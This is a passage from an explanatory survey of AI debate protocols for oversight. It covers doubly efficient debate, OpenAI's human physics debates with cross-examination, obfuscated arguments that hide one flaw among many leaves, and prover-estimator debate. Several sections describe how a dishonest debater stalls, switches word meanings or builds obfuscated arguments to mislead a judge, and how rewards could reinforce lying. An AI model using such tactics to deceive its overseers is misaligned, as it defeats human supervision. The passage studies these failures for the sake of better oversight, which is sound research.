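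Every computation of T steps satisfies the condition if K can grow in proportion to T, so the assumption matters only when K is much smaller than T. A larger K makes the judge's check stricter. For K = 1, the judge accepts any stated probability within 1/600 of the observed share, so Alice's 0.001 would pass. For K = 1,000, the tolerance is 1/600,000 and the judge would catch her, but would have to question far more people.

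Brown-Cohen and colleagues defend the assumption by arguing that a result sensitive to tiny errors is hardly worth computing. Their example is a population's yes-or-no answers, where small errors barely affect the mean but a single error changes whether the number of "yes" answers is odd or even.

The argument is persuasive for odd and even numbers, but less so for the paper's opening example of laws and contracts, in which every passage has to be right and a misplaced comma has cost millions of dollars. A review that rejects a contract if any of 1,000 passages fails may be as sensitive as the plan with 1,000 studies. The plan would be less sensitive if it put each question to three people and took the majority answer. The same false probabilities would then give Alice a 0.3% chance of winning instead of 63%, but K would fall only from 1,000 to about 35.

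Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, use a similar assumption to remove Bob. They assume that the output stays the same even if a small fraction ε of the oracle's answers are wrong. One untrusted model then does the computation, and the judge spot-checks a random sample of the answers, on the order of 1/ε answers in the version with the fewest checks. A wrong output would need more than a fraction ε of the answers to be false, so the checks would probably find a false one. Chen and colleagues prefer this method to debate because they doubt that it is realistic to expect two models of equal ability, one of them truthful, as debate requires.

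Their method can't save the judge work when the output depends on every answer being right, because the judge would have to check them all. An opponent is most valuable in such cases. If judgements are fixed, the write-out protocol lets Bob expose one false entry among a million without any assumption about robustness. A single judgement can also be decisive in these cases. In a robust computation, no single wrong judgement can change the output, so a wrong result always involves many errors and a trainer would have to divide the blame among them.

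*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) lets Bob attack an argument for its sensitivity to errors. Suppose a claim is true if most of 99 papers support it, and Alice says that 50 do. One bad paper would overturn her case, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it. Under the debate's rules, he can win by showing that the argument is this fragile, which faults how Alice built it rather than any particular paper. If Alice says instead that two thirds of the papers support the claim when most don't, at least a quarter of the papers she relies on must be false, and Bob can expect to find one by checking a few at random.

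### How many people the judge has to ask

The number of human answers in Theorem 6.2 is of order K². Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this constant when K is fixed, meaning that it doesn't grow with the length T of the computation. The constant itself is very large. If Bob aborts, the judge collects r answers, where

d = ⌈150K⌉ and r = 192 d² log 100

The brackets mean rounding up, and the logarithm is the natural one. For K = 1,

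r = 192 × 150² × 4.605 ≈ 19.9 million

So for K = 1, the judge would need about 20 million opinions on whether one caffeine study is clearly flawed, and Alice would win only if between about 74.83% and 75.17% of people said it was. For K = 2, the judge would need 80 million opinions. Having people answer every question in the original plan would take at most T answers, so for K = 1 the protocol reduces human work only if the plan has more than about 20 million steps.

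The debaters also need a lot of computation. In the proof, an honest debater estimates each probability by sampling its own predictions of what people would say. For a plan of a million steps, the formulas require about 80 million predictions at every step. A model that could state accurate probabilities directly would avoid most of this work.

The constants in the proof could be smaller. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, is tighter than the bound in the proof and gives the same reliability with 32 d² log 100 answers, or about 3.3 million for K = 1. The Lean version has different constants, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend trusting in case of doubt. Its random draws also come from outside the debate instead of from the two debaters. *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization*, the documentation for the Lean code, says that the Lean proof counts only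 questions to the oracle as time. Its Lipschitz condition is also slightly weaker, because it has to hold only for the input under debate.

A practical judge would ask far fewer people and accept a coarser check. With 100 raters, a true share of 75% would typically come out between 71% and 79%. Such a check could catch Alice if she said 75% when the truth was 50%, and training could act on that label. It would miss many errors of one or two percentage points, which can add up over a long plan.

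### The full argument must exist on paper

In the caffeine example the researcher supplied the plan, but Brown-Cohen and colleagues also cover the case where the researcher only asks the question and Alice devises the plan. In complexity theory, her plan with a justification for each step is called a witness, meaning a proposed solution that someone can check. M becomes instructions to read the plan and its justification, confirm that each step is clearly correct, and then carry out the plan. The debaters run the write-out protocol on this larger task if judgements are fixed (Theorem 7.1), or the noisy version if they aren't (Theorem 7.2).

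The bounds on the judge's work have the same form as before. The bound on the honest debaters' time counts only the time after they have the witness, so it leaves out the work of finding a good plan. The judge's check doesn't fully account for that work either. If Alice chooses a bad plan when a good one was available, that choice is her decisive mistake, but the judge can reject only a later entry, such as one where she says that a person would approve a faulty step. If she reports honestly that the plan fails, she loses without having written a false entry.

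In every version, Alice must write out the whole argument in steps that people could check, even though the judge will look at only one of them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this a key limitation. Their theorems apply to computations that a person could have verified by reading the entire transcript, and an advanced system might reach conclusions that have no transcript of manageable length. For example, a model might translate a sentence well because of patterns it learned from billions of others, and a full justification in human terms could be far too long to write. Li and colleagues therefore describe doubly efficient debate as a solution for a more limited class of problems than later recursive protocols. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) introduces one such protocol, in which Alice expands only the parts of her argument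 that the debate reaches.

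## Human debates before and after the rules fixed one claim at a time

A running total in the sum of eight numbers is either right or wrong, and its meaning is clear, but the meaning of a claim in ordinary language is harder to settle. In 2019 and 2020, a team at OpenAI had people debate physics questions, first in free-form debates and then under recursive rules that settled one claim at a time. Because the team tried both formats, its write-ups explain what it thought free-form debate lacked and why it added each rule.

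### The questions, the debaters and the judges

Barnes and colleagues used people as stand-ins for AI systems. Two debaters who understood a physics problem argued in front of a judge who didn't. One debater honestly defended the correct answer, while the other defended an answer that was clearly worse. The team wanted judges to pick the correct answer more than 90% of the time within ten minutes.

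The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short problems that need careful thought but little mathematics. One problem is what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. The level stays the same, because floating ice displaces its own weight of water and then melts into that amount of water. The team looked for questions that attentive judges often got wrong and debaters reliably got right. They had trouble with a question about slinkies, because videos showed what happened but none of the debaters could easily explain why.

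At first, the debaters took turns writing statements of up to 350 characters, and the team planned to collect many verdicts from workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. As baselines, the team would use the answers of judges who had seen only the question and of judges who had read a single explanation of either the right or the wrong answer. They dropped this plan, partly because the workers rushed. The debates remained unreliable even when smart, motivated judges spent about an hour on them and could question the debaters. From then on, the team mostly debated among themselves, looked for a failure, changed the rules and tried again.

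The write-ups give no accuracy figures for either kind of debate, and the judges changed along with the rules, so these are observations, not a controlled comparison. Barnes told the podcast AXRP (2021) that "experiments is a slightly strong word" for this work. The rules were also for people, and the team didn't train a model on them, so any claim about their effect on training is inferred from how the rules work.

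### What went wrong in free text

Barnes and colleagues wanted the honest debater to be able to steer the debate to the flaw in the other side's argument. In free-text debates, the honest debater often couldn't. Dishonest debaters ignored questions, called them too vague to answer, or pretended to misunderstand them. Judges lost track of which objections the debaters had dealt with. In many debates, both sides ended up repeating their most persuasive points in slightly different words.

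In one debate about a melting iceberg, Bob was honest and Alice was not. Bob asked her whether the water level would still stay the same if the ice had frozen unevenly, so that its density varied. Alice asked what he meant by varying density, and whether the overall density stayed constant. She then asked him to explain why he gave the same answer for two cases with different densities. Barnes and colleagues say she was pretending not to understand, to stall and gain control of the debate.

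If a judge sided with Alice, it would be hard to say which turn was responsible, because the effect of each turn depends on how the judge reacts to all the others. An honest debater might have asked for clarification as she did. Her request helps her only if Bob moves on to her new question or the judge forgets that she never answered the old one. Bob could insist on an answer, but then he would leave her question unanswered, and the judge might hold that against him.

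Such a debate can still contain a decisive move, but to find it, a trainer would have to know how the judge would rule on every other way the debate could have gone. In a midpoint debate, the trainer only has to rerun the computation.

Some dishonest arguments contained no false statements. The dishonest debater broke the problem down in a misleading way, then made claims that were individually true but led to the wrong answer. Honest debaters seemed to do worse when they could only attack such an argument than when they presented their own argument.

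Barnes told AXRP that a more careful judge wouldn't solve the problem. If two physicists each say the other has made a mistake, a layperson can't tell which alleged mistake to look into. The interviewer, Daniel Filan, said this sounded almost like a credit assignment problem. Barnes replied that the debaters know which mistake is real, so the rules should let them choose where to look. This gives the judge a way to find the error, but it doesn't settle how training should divide the reward once the judge has seen it.

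Free-form debate can still help judges. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, had people debate questions about short stories that the judge hadn't read. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate, and 74% of the time after hearing from a single adviser who argued for the wrong answer half the time. The debaters could show the judge verified quotations from the story, so the judge had some facts to rely on. But the study didn't include recursive debates, so it can't show which kind works better.

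The judges in that study also gave a probability for each answer on every turn, so the debate record shows when their opinions shifted. The debaters' scores depended only on the final probabilities. In 46% of the judges' errors, the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence. Such an omission is hard to blame on one turn, because the debater may have had several chances to make the point.

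### One claim per round

By early 2020, Barnes and colleagues had settled on these rules:

1. Each round starts with a claim by one debater and an objection to it by the other.
2. Both debaters write an argument at the same time, consisting of two to four supporting claims. Together with the claim or objection it supports, each argument can have at most 250 characters.
3. Both then object to particular claims in the other's argument or to its overall structure, again within 250 characters.
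4. A debater who receives an objection either concedes it or challenges it. A conceded objection becomes part of that debater's argument.
5. One of the challenged objections, together with the claim it attacks, becomes the subject of the next round.
6. The debate ends when no challenged objections are left or it reaches the maximum number of rounds. The judge decides whether the last claim is more accurate and helpful with the objection or without it. Whoever wins this round wins the whole debate.

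Alice can no longer leave an objection unanswered, because she has to concede it or defend her claim against it. Both debaters also present their own arguments at the same time, so neither can go first with a misleading breakdown of the problem.

The write-up illustrates the rules with a debate about prime numbers. Alice says there are nine primes up to 20, when there are eight.

| Round | Alice's claim | Bob's objection |
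|---|---|---|
| 1 | There are 9 primes up to 20 | There are 8 |
| 2 | There are 5 primes up to 10 | There are 4 |
| 3 | There are 2 primes between 5 and 10 | There is only 1 |

The judge only has to look for primes between 5 and 10, and finds only one, 7. As in the midpoint protocol, the decisive move came earlier, when Alice said there were nine primes up to 20.

### Words that change their meaning

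Alice's last claim is false only if "between 5 and 10" leaves out 5. If it includes 5, there are two primes in the range and her claim is true. But then she has counted 5 twice, because it is also one of the three primes up to 5, so her total of five primes up to 10 doesn't follow. Unless the meaning is fixed, she can include 5 when Bob disputes the number of primes between 5 and 10, and leave it out when he disputes the addition.

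The team met this problem in a physics debate. Alice argued that when the air escapes from an iceberg, the iceberg's displacement increases, so the water spills over the edge of the tub. "The iceberg" can mean the ice alone, which displaces more water as it sinks lower, or the ice and the trapped air together, whose total displacement doesn't increase. Alice's claim about displacement is true only of the ice alone, but the water would spill over only if the total displacement increased. Honest debaters couldn't reliably explain this switch in meaning to the judge in the few characters they had.

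If Alice can always switch like this, Bob makes no mistake in choosing a branch, because he would lose on either one. A terminal reward would still discourage his choice and reinforce Alice's vague wording. The judge can't correct this by checking the last claim more carefully, because Alice has already picked the reading that makes it true.

The team fixed this with cross-examination, in which a debater questions an earlier copy of the opponent. When Alice makes a statement, a copy of her is saved, and Bob can later ask it what she meant. The copy doesn't know which branch the debate has taken, so it can't pick the convenient reading. If it says that "the iceberg" means only the ice, Bob disputes that the water spills over. If it says that the air is included, he disputes that the displacement increases. If it gives different answers when he repeats the question, he can show the judge the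 contradiction. Each question and answer can be up to 200 characters long, and the judge reads only the ones that a debater quotes.

Cross-examination helps assign credit because it fixes what Alice's statement meant when she made it, so nothing she says later can change whether it was true. The trainer still has to determine whether the statement was true and decide how to use that answer.

Barnes first considered making the debaters write down in advance every claim they might need, much as Alice writes out a whole computation transcript in the write-out protocol. But an open-ended argument allows far too many challenges to prepare for.

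Nobody can save a copy of a person, so the team designed substitutes. One was to replay the debate from an earlier round whenever an answer surprised the debater who had asked the question. This required good faith, because a losing debater could keep demanding replays. Another was to ask a teammate who had seen only the earlier rounds, but the team hadn't tested this when they published the rules. Their report that cross-examination "seems to help in practice" is therefore about people imitating the procedure.

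They were also unsure how it would affect training. If Alice and Bob are copies of one model, each can predict the other. Alice benefits when Bob can't predict her answers, but all her copies have to give the same answer without communicating. Barnes and colleagues think this game has no equilibrium, meaning no pair of strategies where neither side could gain by changing its own strategy alone. If so, the game may also have no perfect-play value, in which case the definition of a decisive move would not apply.

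### True claims, repeated questions and stated probabilities

In December 2020, Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, described several more problems and the rules they had added to fix them.

The first problem was that an argument can mislead even when every subclaim is true. Suppose Alice counts the primes up to 10 by splitting them into two ranges, and openly includes 5 in both. There are three primes up to 5 and two from 5 to 10, so Bob loses if he disputes either number, but her total of five is still wrong. Each round therefore includes a further question about which answer is better, given everything the debaters have said in that round. Bob can make this question the subject of the next round and argue that the two numbers don't add up to the number of primes up to 10, and the judge can then reject Alice's step from the subclaims to the total. Without this question, there would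 be no false subclaim for Bob to dispute or for a trainer to discourage.

The debaters also argue about which of two answers is better, instead of whether a claim is true. This rule avoids arguments over claims that are hard to call true or false, such as "the king of France is bald" when France has no king. But it makes the verdict less useful as a label, because a losing answer may contain no false statement.

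Choosing at random which debater picked the next claim caused another problem. Alice could return to the same question whenever it was her turn to pick, and the debate might never reach a claim simple enough for the judge. Under the new rule, a debater has to give up a small part of their score to choose the next claim. If neither is willing, the debate ends, and if both are, one of them is picked at random. Barnes explained on AXRP that an honest debater who knows where the mistake is will win these points back at the end, while a dishonest debater who attacks a sound argument will keep losing points without finding a mistake.

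Suppose a win is worth +1, a loss is worth −1, and Bob loses 0.1 for each choice he makes. If he makes three choices and reaches Alice's error, he finishes with 0.7. If he makes three choices and ends at a true claim, he finishes with −1.3. The deduction is a negative reward for an individual move, and none of the earlier protocols had a reward for individual moves. It discourages Bob from prolonging a debate he expects to lose, but because it is the same for good and bad choices, it doesn't show which of his three choices was wrong. His only evidence about that is the final verdict, which applies to all three.

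The idea came up again in 2026 in a comment on *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety*, a post about critics who hold back their best argument until the last turn. The commenter suggested that Alice could pay for another round to answer that argument.

Stated probabilities caused a different difficulty. Suppose that Bob gives a claim a 98% chance of being true, which is accurate, and Alice gives it 99.99%. The claim turns out to be true 98% of the time, and each time Alice's answer looks better. If the reward depends only on who wins, training will favour overconfidence. Barnes and Christiano instead score the debaters by how much probability each gave to what turned out to be the case. With natural logarithms, Alice's average score relative to Bob's is

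0.98 × ln(0.9999 / 0.98) + 0.02 × ln(0.0001 / 0.02) ≈ 0.020 − 0.106 = −0.086

So Alice does worse on average under this score, but in a single debate she has a 98% chance of gaining 0.02 and a 2% chance of losing 5.3. Most debates would therefore still reinforce her overconfidence slightly.

Bob may also know that two of Alice's claims can't both be true but not know which one is false. If he gives each a 50% chance, he seems to allow that both might be true. The rules therefore let him judge the second claim assuming the first is true. He can then give the first claim 50% and the second 0% to show that he disputes the combination.

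### How local the verdict was

The judge was supposed to concentrate on the last round but received the text of every round. Earlier rounds were sometimes needed to understand the last claim. For example, a phrase like "the displacement due to the iceberg" depends on the argument it came from, while anyone can understand "there are 2 primes between 5 and 10" without context. The check was therefore mostly local, but became less so the more the debaters relied on ideas unfamiliar to the judge.

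By August 2020, judges had five minutes for the final round, and Barnes was looking for people who could win dishonestly against trained honest debaters, starting with a small pilot. Barnes and Christiano got poor verdicts from online workers until they introduced a screening test. They accepted only people who answered all five reasoning questions correctly and got at least one easy physics question wrong, so that the debate problems would still be hard for them.

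Judges were told to assume that at least one debater was completely honest, so a debater caught in a lie should lose. This makes judging easier, because the judge can look for a lie instead of weighing two whole arguments. But it could make training harder, because both models might make false statements early on, and one that became somewhat more honest could keep losing. Barnes and colleagues worry that without reward for partial improvement, models may not learn the honest strategy.

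The verdict also depended on who chose the branch. Under the early 2020 rules, the dishonest debater chose it, which was a deliberately hard test for the honest side. Suppose Bob is honest and raises two strong objections and a weak one. Alice, who is dishonest, challenges all three and picks the weak one for the next round, and Bob loses. The last round points to Bob's mistake, but a terminal reward would also discourage his two strong objections.

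In *How should AI debate be judged?*, posted on the AI Alignment Forum, abramdemski (2020) asked what the judge should do when the debaters dispute each other's statements. Christiano replied that once a debate moved to a new claim, the judge decided only that claim and ignored the original disagreement. He added that a forthcoming version would return to the original claim afterwards. A debater whose original claim was untenable would eventually receive a penalty for it, in addition to any gain or loss from the subclaim debate. This would be much closer to local credit, because each claim would have its own reward. In December, however, Barnes and Christiano still described the winner of the final round as the winner of the debate.

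The honest debater has to know which branch contains the error, no matter who chooses the branch. In the same experiments, the team came across arguments that both debaters knew were flawed, though neither could find the flaw.

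## Arguments whose flaw neither debater can find

Every protocol so far relies on Bob to say where Alice's error is. He disputes one half of a computation, names an entry in a transcript, or objects to a particular claim. He couldn't do this for the flawed arguments that came up in the physics debates, because they were large and had only a few bad steps. Barnes and Christiano called these obfuscated arguments.

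According to a comment on *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, an essay about what debate has to assume, debate doesn't require the human to break a question down into subquestions, but it does require debaters powerful enough to find the whole tree of subclaims and their correct answers. That assumption fails here because real debaters, unlike those with unlimited computing power, can't always do this. Researchers had known for years that perfect play might be too hard to compute. The new finding was that people could create such cases in ordinary language, apparently for every physics question the team was studying.

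### A factor that nobody can find

Barnes and Christiano's simplest example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large secret primes. Anyone with a computer can show that such a number is composite (not prime) without finding either factor. If an odd number N is prime, then 2ᴺ⁻¹ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by N. For N = 91, the remainder is 64, so 91 isn't prime, but the calculation doesn't reveal the factors, 7 and 13. The Miller–Rabin test refines this idea and is fast even for numbers with hundreds of digits.

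Suppose Alice claims that RSA-2048 is prime. Bob runs a primality test and knows that she is wrong. In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' version of this example, from their paper on prover-estimator debate, Alice divides the possible factors into q intervals and claims that none of them contains a factor. Bob picks an interval, Alice divides it the same way, and they continue until the judge can check the remaining numbers by division. Alice only has to cover the numbers up to the square root of RSA-2048, because every composite number has a prime factor no larger than its square root. Exactly one of the two secret primes is in that range, so exactly one of her first q claims is false.

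The range contains about 2¹⁰²⁴ numbers. With two intervals per round, a Bob who always picked the false one would reach the factor after about 1,024 choices and so factor RSA-2048, which nobody is known to have done. If he can't tell which interval is false, his only safe strategy is to check every interval. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a 2024 follow-up to the doubly efficient debate paper, explains that this removes all the savings that recursion was meant to bring.

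Checking a factor is easy for the judge compared with finding one. In September 2026 an engineer posted a 130-digit factor of RSA-260, a smaller number, and Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?* notes that anyone could confirm it with one division. Factoring RSA-250, the previous number on the list, had taken several months and tens of thousands of computers.

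Nobody has proved that factoring is hard. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced in December that their unreleased models had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but did not say which algorithms were affected. According to bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026), the Financial Times reported that RSA-2048 is not one of them. If someone found a fast way to factor, the example would need a different hard problem.

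Bob can still tell the judge that one of Alice's intervals must be wrong, although he doesn't know which. But a dishonest Bob could say the same about an honest argument. Suppose Alice correctly answers that RSA-2048 is composite, and defends the primality test by stating a lemma and claiming that the lemma proves the test reliable. Bob replies that one of these two steps is wrong and that he can't tell which. In both debates the judge sees a long argument, one debater who trusts it and another who says it has a flaw somewhere. A step the judge checks will always be correct in the honest argument and almost always correct in the dishonest one.

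Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat debate. An honest debater could explain that errors in a short proof are much easier to find than factors of a huge number. Bob's failure to find an error is then evidence that there isn't one, while his failure to find a factor is only very weak evidence that the number has none. The problem is serious only when the honest debater can't give the judge an explanation like this.

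### One false leaf among many

The 2020 post also uses a construction in formal logic to show how Alice can spread one error thinly without knowing where it ends up. The statement X ⇒ Y, "if X then Y", is false only when X is true and Y is false.

Alice has to defend a false claim F. She picks a proposition A that seems to both debaters as likely to be true as false, and claims A and A ⇒ F. Together these prove F. Since F is false, exactly one of them is false: A ⇒ F if A is true, and A if it isn't. She then picks two more such propositions, B and C, and splits each claim again:

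- To defend A, she claims B ⇒ A and (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A.
- To defend A ⇒ F, she claims C ⇒ (A ⇒ F) and (C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)) ⇒ (A ⇒ F).

The table covers every case. When A is true, B makes no difference, and when A is false, C makes none.

| Case | B ⇒ A | (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A | C ⇒ (A ⇒ F) | (C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)) ⇒ (A ⇒ F) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A true, C true | True | True | **False** | True |
| A true, C false | True | True | True | **False** |
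| A false, B true | **False** | True | True | True |
| A false, B false | True | **False** | True | True |

Each row has one false leaf, and each leaf is false in one row. If A, B and C are like independent coin tosses, every row has probability 1/4, so each leaf is false with probability 1/4.

Alice can repeat this step as often as she likes, because it works on any claim X. She picks a new proposition N and replaces X with N ⇒ X and (N ⇒ X) ⇒ X. If X is true, both are true. If X is false, exactly one is false, and which one depends on N. Each round of splitting therefore doubles the number of leaves, but a false original claim still produces only one false leaf. After ten rounds there are 1,024 leaves, and any given leaf is true with probability 99.9%.

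Every inference in this argument is valid, and Alice needs no more knowledge than Bob to produce it. But each split makes the leaves longer rather than simpler, and a judge who doesn't know whether A, B and C are true can't check them. The construction explains how an error can stay hidden, but a judge couldn't finish a debate built this way.

### The physics trees

For physics questions, Barnes and Christiano give an informal version of the same recipe. Alice looks for a subclaim that is probably true if her answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if her answer is wrong. The subclaim must also sound like something an honest debater would say and be strong enough to support her answer if she can assume it. She argues that the subclaim is true and that her answer follows from it, then defends both claims the same way. After enough repetitions, either she is defending something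 true or she has collected so many false assumptions that she can easily defend a false claim.

The team drew such trees for problems about an iceberg, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. Each node is a question with an honest and a dishonest answer, and its dishonest answer should follow from the dishonest answers to the questions below it. The flaw is either a dishonest answer that doesn't follow from those below it or one that is clearly worse than the honest answer to the same question. Barnes and Christiano could see no easy way to find it without reading every node. At the early branches, neither half looked more suspicious.

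The trees for the honest arguments were hardly simpler. Two had about 30 nodes each with less than half of the tree drawn, and a single mistake could have undermined the whole argument. At the leaves, the debaters disagreed most when one was almost 100% sure and the other was 96% sure. The judge would often have had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable to expect.

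This evidence is only suggestive. Barnes told AXRP that the team hadn't "robustly experimentally shown" that debaters can construct such arguments at will. They had written a number of them, looked them over and concluded that someone with practice could become good at writing them. When a reader asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws, the answer was that the team hadn't tested this systematically. The team had also picked the questions for being confusing, so a physicist with a few weeks of practice on similar problems might do better.

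### What Bob could learn from losing

Suppose Alice makes q subclaims in each round, the debate lasts d rounds, and a single flaw is hidden among the qᵈ leaves. If Bob can only guess, he has to guess right every time, so he reaches the flaw with probability

(1/q)ᵈ = 1/qᵈ

With q = 4 and d = 5, this is one debate in 1,024.

In each of the other 1,023 debates, Bob makes a decisive mistake when he first picks a true subclaim, which happens in round 1 three times out of four. As in the earlier protocols, a terminal reward of −1 discourages all five of his choices. But given what Bob could know, even the choice that lost the debate was as good as any other, because each of the four subclaims gives him the same chance of winning when averaged over the places where the flaw might be. The advantage of every choice is therefore zero, and the updates cancel out over many debates.

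More precise credit wouldn't help. A trainer who created the numbers for these debates by multiplying two primes could label exactly which of Bob's choices was wrong in each debate. Bob still couldn't use these labels to pick the right interval for the next number, which has different factors, unless he somehow learned from them how to factor. In the sum of eight numbers, a label was useful because Bob could have found the false half himself by adding. The physics trees may be an intermediate case, since a debater who saw the flaws in enough of them might begin to recognise where flaws tend to be.

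Alice's false claim wins 1,023 debates out of 1,024, for an average reward of 0.998, and each win reinforces the opening lie and every misleading split. If the true answer always wins, its average reward is 1, which is only about 0.002 higher. But if the judge misunderstands a difficult leaf and rules against an honest Alice in one debate out of 100, the true answer's average reward falls to 0.98, and she does better by lying.

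### Ruling out suspicious arguments

One early reply, which Barnes suggested on AXRP, was for debate rules to ban particular kinds of argument that look obfuscated. Banning interval-by-interval searches for factors would deal with the RSA example. It would also improve the training signal, because the rules would penalize Alice for splitting the problem that way, without the judge having to find the false interval.

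For the physics trees, though, nobody knew how to describe what to ban. Obfuscated arguments are long and fail if any step fails, but the same was true of the honest trees. Obfuscated arguments also don't reflect how the debater reached the conclusion, but an honest expert who used an intuitive shortcut may also have to build a different argument for the judge, because a layperson has no reason to trust the shortcut. A ban on either feature would therefore penalise many honest arguments.

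A commenter on the 2020 post suggested letting Bob start a debate about whether Alice's argument is obfuscated. The reply agreed that this was the obvious next step, but doubted that Bob could win it. Bob may have only a sense, from solving many physics problems, that Alice's approach is messy, and he can't break that sense down into steps that a judge could check. Barnes had this sense about mechanics, where an argument about energy is usually simpler than one about forces, but said that in quantum physics she would have no idea which approaches were reasonable. A dishonest Bob could also claim to find an honest argument messy.

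### Testing whether Alice knows what she claims

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* proposes that Bob show that Alice can't answer the kind of question her argument depends on. In the factoring debate, he multiplies two primes and asks a fresh copy of Alice whether a particular interval contains a factor of the product. Bob knows the answer because he chose the primes. If she gets it wrong, he can continue the debate on that question and win; otherwise, he has to go back to her original argument.

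This would be a better lesson for Alice than most of the verdicts so far, because it would penalise her for claiming to know things she doesn't, which is what makes the interval argument dishonest. It works only if Bob can create a question together with its answer and Alice can't tell his question from a real one. The post gives a counterexample to the first condition. For some puzzles that use a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input unpredictably, creating one with a known answer is itself too hard.

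A commenter asked why Alice couldn't answer "I don't know" to Bob's test. The reply was that the protocol would need to assume that the test and the original question are equally difficult, so that her ignorance about one counted against her claims about the other, and that nobody knew how to state this assumption in a useful form.

### Writing everything out

Another commenter proposed that both debaters write out their full arguments in language the judge can understand, and then quote from each other's arguments. Like the write-out protocol, this prevents Alice from claiming more than she can write out. She can't list 2¹⁰²⁴ trial divisions, but an honest debater can write out a proof that a primality test works. If Alice's argument has only 1,024 leaves, Bob can read them all, or the trainer can use a model that imitates human judgement to check each one.

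According to the reply, this works and is close to how debate would probably run in practice. But it means giving up the original hope that a short debate could settle a question whose full argument is too long to write. In complexity theory terms, debate would then reach only MA instead of PSPACE. MA is roughly the class of problems with a written proof that a computer can check quickly using some random choices.

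### Arguments that survive a random search

Barnes and Christiano concluded that people can trust an argument only if a debater who chose branches at random would have a reasonable chance of finding a flaw. The debater has that chance if the argument is small enough, or if it is robust, meaning that its conclusion holds unless many of its steps are wrong.

Li and colleagues later worked out how much robustness helps. In their example, Alice falsely claims that two thirds of 99 papers support her. If Bob picks at random among the papers she relies on, he has at least a one in four chance of picking a bad one. Over five rounds, he catches her with probability at least (1/4)⁵, or 1 in 1,024. If all 99 papers had to be sound in every round, a single flaw could be hidden in any one of 99⁵ leaves, or about 9.5 billion.

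In general, Bob's chance is at least 1/ρᵈ, where ρ measures how sensitive each conclusion is to errors in the claims below it. When every subclaim has to be true, ρ equals q and he gains nothing. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it treats human judgement as a black box that only answers questions.

Robustness therefore reduces the number of debates a random search needs, but it doesn't help Bob work out where to look. If he has a 1 in 1,024 chance of catching Alice in each debate, about 3,000 debates on the same claim would give him a 95% chance of catching her at least once. Bob would still learn nothing from his losing choices, because he is already supposed to choose at random. Alice, however, can learn that she will eventually lose a debate over a false claim if the trainer repeats it often enough.

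Barnes and Christiano believed that many important decisions have no argument that is small or robust enough. For example, a model may rely on a rule of thumb because it worked throughout training. Barnes explained on AXRP that a debater could in principle defend such a rule by stating how well it did on each half of the training data and letting the opponent challenge either figure. But an efficient model doesn't remember the individual examples, so neither debater could say which figure was wrong. An honest Alice who is right about the rule would then look no different from a dishonest one who is hiding an error.

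They saw two ways forward: find a restricted class of arguments in which debaters can reliably locate flaws, or find a way to trust what models learn from data without debating it. Prover-estimator debate instead has Bob give a probability for each subclaim, which he can do without knowing where the flaw is.

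## Prover-estimator debate, which pays rewards in every round

In prover-estimator debate, Bob, the estimator, only gives probabilities, so Alice, the prover, chooses where to continue. Each round also has its own reward, so the training signal is no longer a single verdict at the end.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced the protocol in June 2025. In a revised version dated 23 July 2026, they corrected an error in the main theorem by redefining stability, the condition that limits how much small errors about subclaims can change the answer to the claim above them.

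### Rules and rewards

In the revised version, Alice first says whether a claim is true, and Bob gives the probability that it is. The trainer draws "true" or "false" at random using Bob's probability, and pays Alice a small opening reward if the draw matches her answer. Each round then goes as follows:

1. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too low, too high or about right.
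2. She splits the claim into q subclaims. An agreed rule combines their answers, such as "the claim is true if most of the subclaims are true".
3. Bob gives a probability for every possible combination of answers to the subclaims.
4. The trainer draws one combination using these probabilities, works out what it implies for the current claim, and compares the result with Bob's earlier probability. Alice gains if the difference is in the direction she named, and loses if it is in the other direction.
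5. Alice picks a subclaim for the next round. Bob's new probability for it becomes the one she can challenge.

In the last round, the oracle answers and there is no split. As in cross-examination, a fresh copy of Alice supplies the evidence the oracle judges.

The reward in each round is

R_k = rᵏ × a_k × (m_k − p_k)

The factors are:

- k is the number of rounds still to come. It starts at d and is 0 in the last round.
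- p_k is Bob's earlier probability for the current claim.
- m_k is 1 if the drawn combination makes the claim true and 0 if it doesn't. In the last round it is the oracle's answer.
- a_k is Alice's call: +1 if she said "too low", −1 if she said "too high" and 0 if she said "about right".
- r equals 1/ρ, where ρ measures stability. When ρ is above 1, the weight rᵏ grows from round to round and reaches 1 in the last.

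The opening reward is rᵈ⁺¹ if the draw matches Alice's answer and 0 otherwise. Bob receives the negative of everything Alice receives.

A split is ρ-stable if small errors about the subclaims grow by at most a factor of ρ. That is, if Bob's probabilities are wrong about each subclaim with probability at most ε, they are wrong about the claim with probability at most ρε, however his errors are correlated.

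### A true claim and a dishonest estimate

Suppose three drug trials all found a benefit, and Alice claims that most of them did. Bob's estimates are wrong about the majority only when they are wrong about at least two trials. If each estimate is wrong with probability ε, the majority is wrong with probability at most 3ε/2, so ρ is 1.5 and r is 2/3. With only one split, the weights are 4/9 for the opening reward, 2/3 for the first round and 1 for the last round. Alice says "too low" in both rounds.

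Bob's opening estimate of 0.4 earns Alice 4/9 × 0.4 = 0.178 on average. If he then truthfully gives every trial a probability of 1, the claim comes out true and Alice earns 2/3 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.4. The oracle agrees with Bob in the last round, so she earns nothing more and her total is 0.578.

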